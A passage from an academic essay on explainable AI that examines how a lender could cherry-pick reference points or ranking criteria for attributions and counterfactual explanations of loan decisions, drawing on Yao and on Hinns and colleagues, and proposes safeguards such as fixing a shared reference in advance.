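On this view, the scores of −4 and +2 explain why the first successful applicant did better than the refused one, whether or not anyone wants to know. An applicant who wanted a comparison with the second successful applicant has received a correct explanation of a different contrast. Contrast types also fit Miller's distinction between "but" and "rather than" questions. They still leave some choices open, because the two ways of dividing credit for the stone block had the same contrast.

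Pincock's approach makes the made-to-order reference harder to dismiss. If context doesn't determine what counts as an explanation, the scores of 1 and 9 explain a difference between two outputs even if nobody would ask about it. The only objection left is that they don't answer the question somebody asked. That objection is reasonable, since an answer to a different question can mislead an applicant as much as a false answer.

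Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, offers a way to judge whether an explanation serves the person who asked for it. He distinguishes four kinds by what they are for:

- Diagnostic-explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms.
- Explication-explanations make a particular output understandable.
- Expectation-explanations provide stable generalisations about how the model behaves.
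- Role-explanations justify the use of a model by describing its place in a social setting.

The four kinds don't reduce to one another, and each has its own standards of success. Yao builds on Woodward's theory and on Carl Craver's account of mechanisms in neuroscience. On this account, a cause is relevant if it makes a difference to the contrast the person asked about. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labels images as it does may be comparing the importance of different features, or the distribution of labels in two datasets. These comparisons lead to different interventions, so the person has to specify the contrast.

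Yao also separates whether an explanation is accurate from whether it helps anyone understand. The scores of 1 and 9 are accurate, but a comparison with an impossible salary would hardly help an applicant understand the refusal. His scheme gives a reason to object when someone changes the purpose of an explanation after offering it, as when a lender presents scores as advice on how to get a loan and later defends them as a description of the model.

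The lender can still choose which of the two successful applicants to compare with the refused one. The refused applicant asked why they didn't get the loan, and either comparison is a reasonable answer.

### Choosing the question before seeing the answer

If several questions are equally reasonable, the remaining safeguard is to choose one before anyone knows which scores it will produce. Like the rule that a researcher should choose a statistical test before looking at the results, this is meant to stop people from picking a question because its correct answer suits them. Neither contrastive theories nor Woodward's theory requires this precaution. The scores of −4 and +2 are correct whether the lender picked the reference years ago or tried fifty others first.

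Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this problem for counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would reverse a decision, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They define a procedure by the models it uses, the methods that generate explanations and the criterion that ranks them. They call an explanation cherry-picked if the procedure produced another that ranks higher. This definition assumes that someone fixed the criterion without regard to the results.

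In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. It would have approved a man of the same age with a temporary job and an income of 28,000. It would also have approved a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of 26,000. The first alternative changes two features and the second changes three, so a lender that promised to report the alternative with the fewest changes should report the first, which would reveal that the decision depended on gender.

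The lender can avoid this by changing the criterion after seeing both alternatives. If it rescales the features and measures each alternative's distance from the applicant, the first is 1.044 away and the second is 1.025 away, so the second is now the better explanation by a common and respectable criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance". The lender could do the same with an attribution by changing the reference instead of the criterion.

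An auditor may have little chance of noticing. In a test on census data about income, Hinns and colleagues imagined a provider who claimed to report the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the claim, and only eight of the first 100 needed more changes than an available alternative. When the search method involves chance, random variation can also hide the restriction. In 25 of 100 comparisons using different random seeds, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one.

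Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the explanations alone whether someone cherry-picked them, if any model and any method are allowed. Even with the full code, an auditor can check only the procedure the provider disclosed, not the alternatives the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues conclude that reproducible and standardised procedures are a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

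The problem is at least as bad for attributions of a simple model. The lender's scores have no random variation, so an auditor who recalculates them for the stated reference will get exactly −4 and +2, but will learn nothing about why the lender chose that reference.

Sarpong and Commey trace attributions to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path the calculation follows, which variations count as local, and what quantity a network passes back through its layers. Because no method is free of such assumptions, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Stating the choices makes a score testable. "Salary counted for 9" is too vague to be true or false, but "salary counted for 9 compared with (2.5, −5)" is true, and the same claim about (0, 0) is false. A reader would also see that (2.5, −5) is a strange reference.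 But stating these five choices wouldn't expose the lender who picked one real applicant over another, unless the lender also reported when it made the choice and what else it had tried.

Choosing the reference before calculating the scores isn't enough either, because anyone who knows the weights of a linear model can predict the scores for a reference without running the program. A better rule is to choose the reference before seeing the applicant and then use it for everyone. The formula for a reference that produces the desired scores contains the applicant's own values $x_i$, so that reference will usually give different scores for the next applicant.

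For a linear model, a shared reference also makes some claims independent of the choice. If $x$ and $z$ are two applicants, the reference cancels when one subtracts their scores:

$$w_i(x_i - r_i) - w_i(z_i - r_i) = w_i(x_i - z_i)$$

Suppose a second refused applicant has been in the job for one year and earns 80,000 euros, which also gives 10 points. If both applicants are compared with the same reference, the first applicant's score for time in the job is 4 points higher than the second's, and the first applicant's score for salary is 4 points lower. The lender therefore can't tell the first applicant that time in the job was the main problem and the second that salary was, because if the first applicant scores lower for time in the job than for salary, the second must do so by a wider margin. The same holds if the reference is a distribution. In models where features interact, the reference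 doesn't cancel exactly when one applicant's scores are subtracted from the other's, so sharing a reference gives less protection against such pairs of explanations.

A lender that knows its applicants could still choose a shared reference to influence which factor its notices name. If it compares everyone with a successful applicant who earns 100,000 euros and has been in the job for one year, nobody with at least a year's service can get a negative score for time in the job. The lender would then name salary in nearly every notice, even though the model gives two more years in the job the same weight as an extra 40,000 euros a year.
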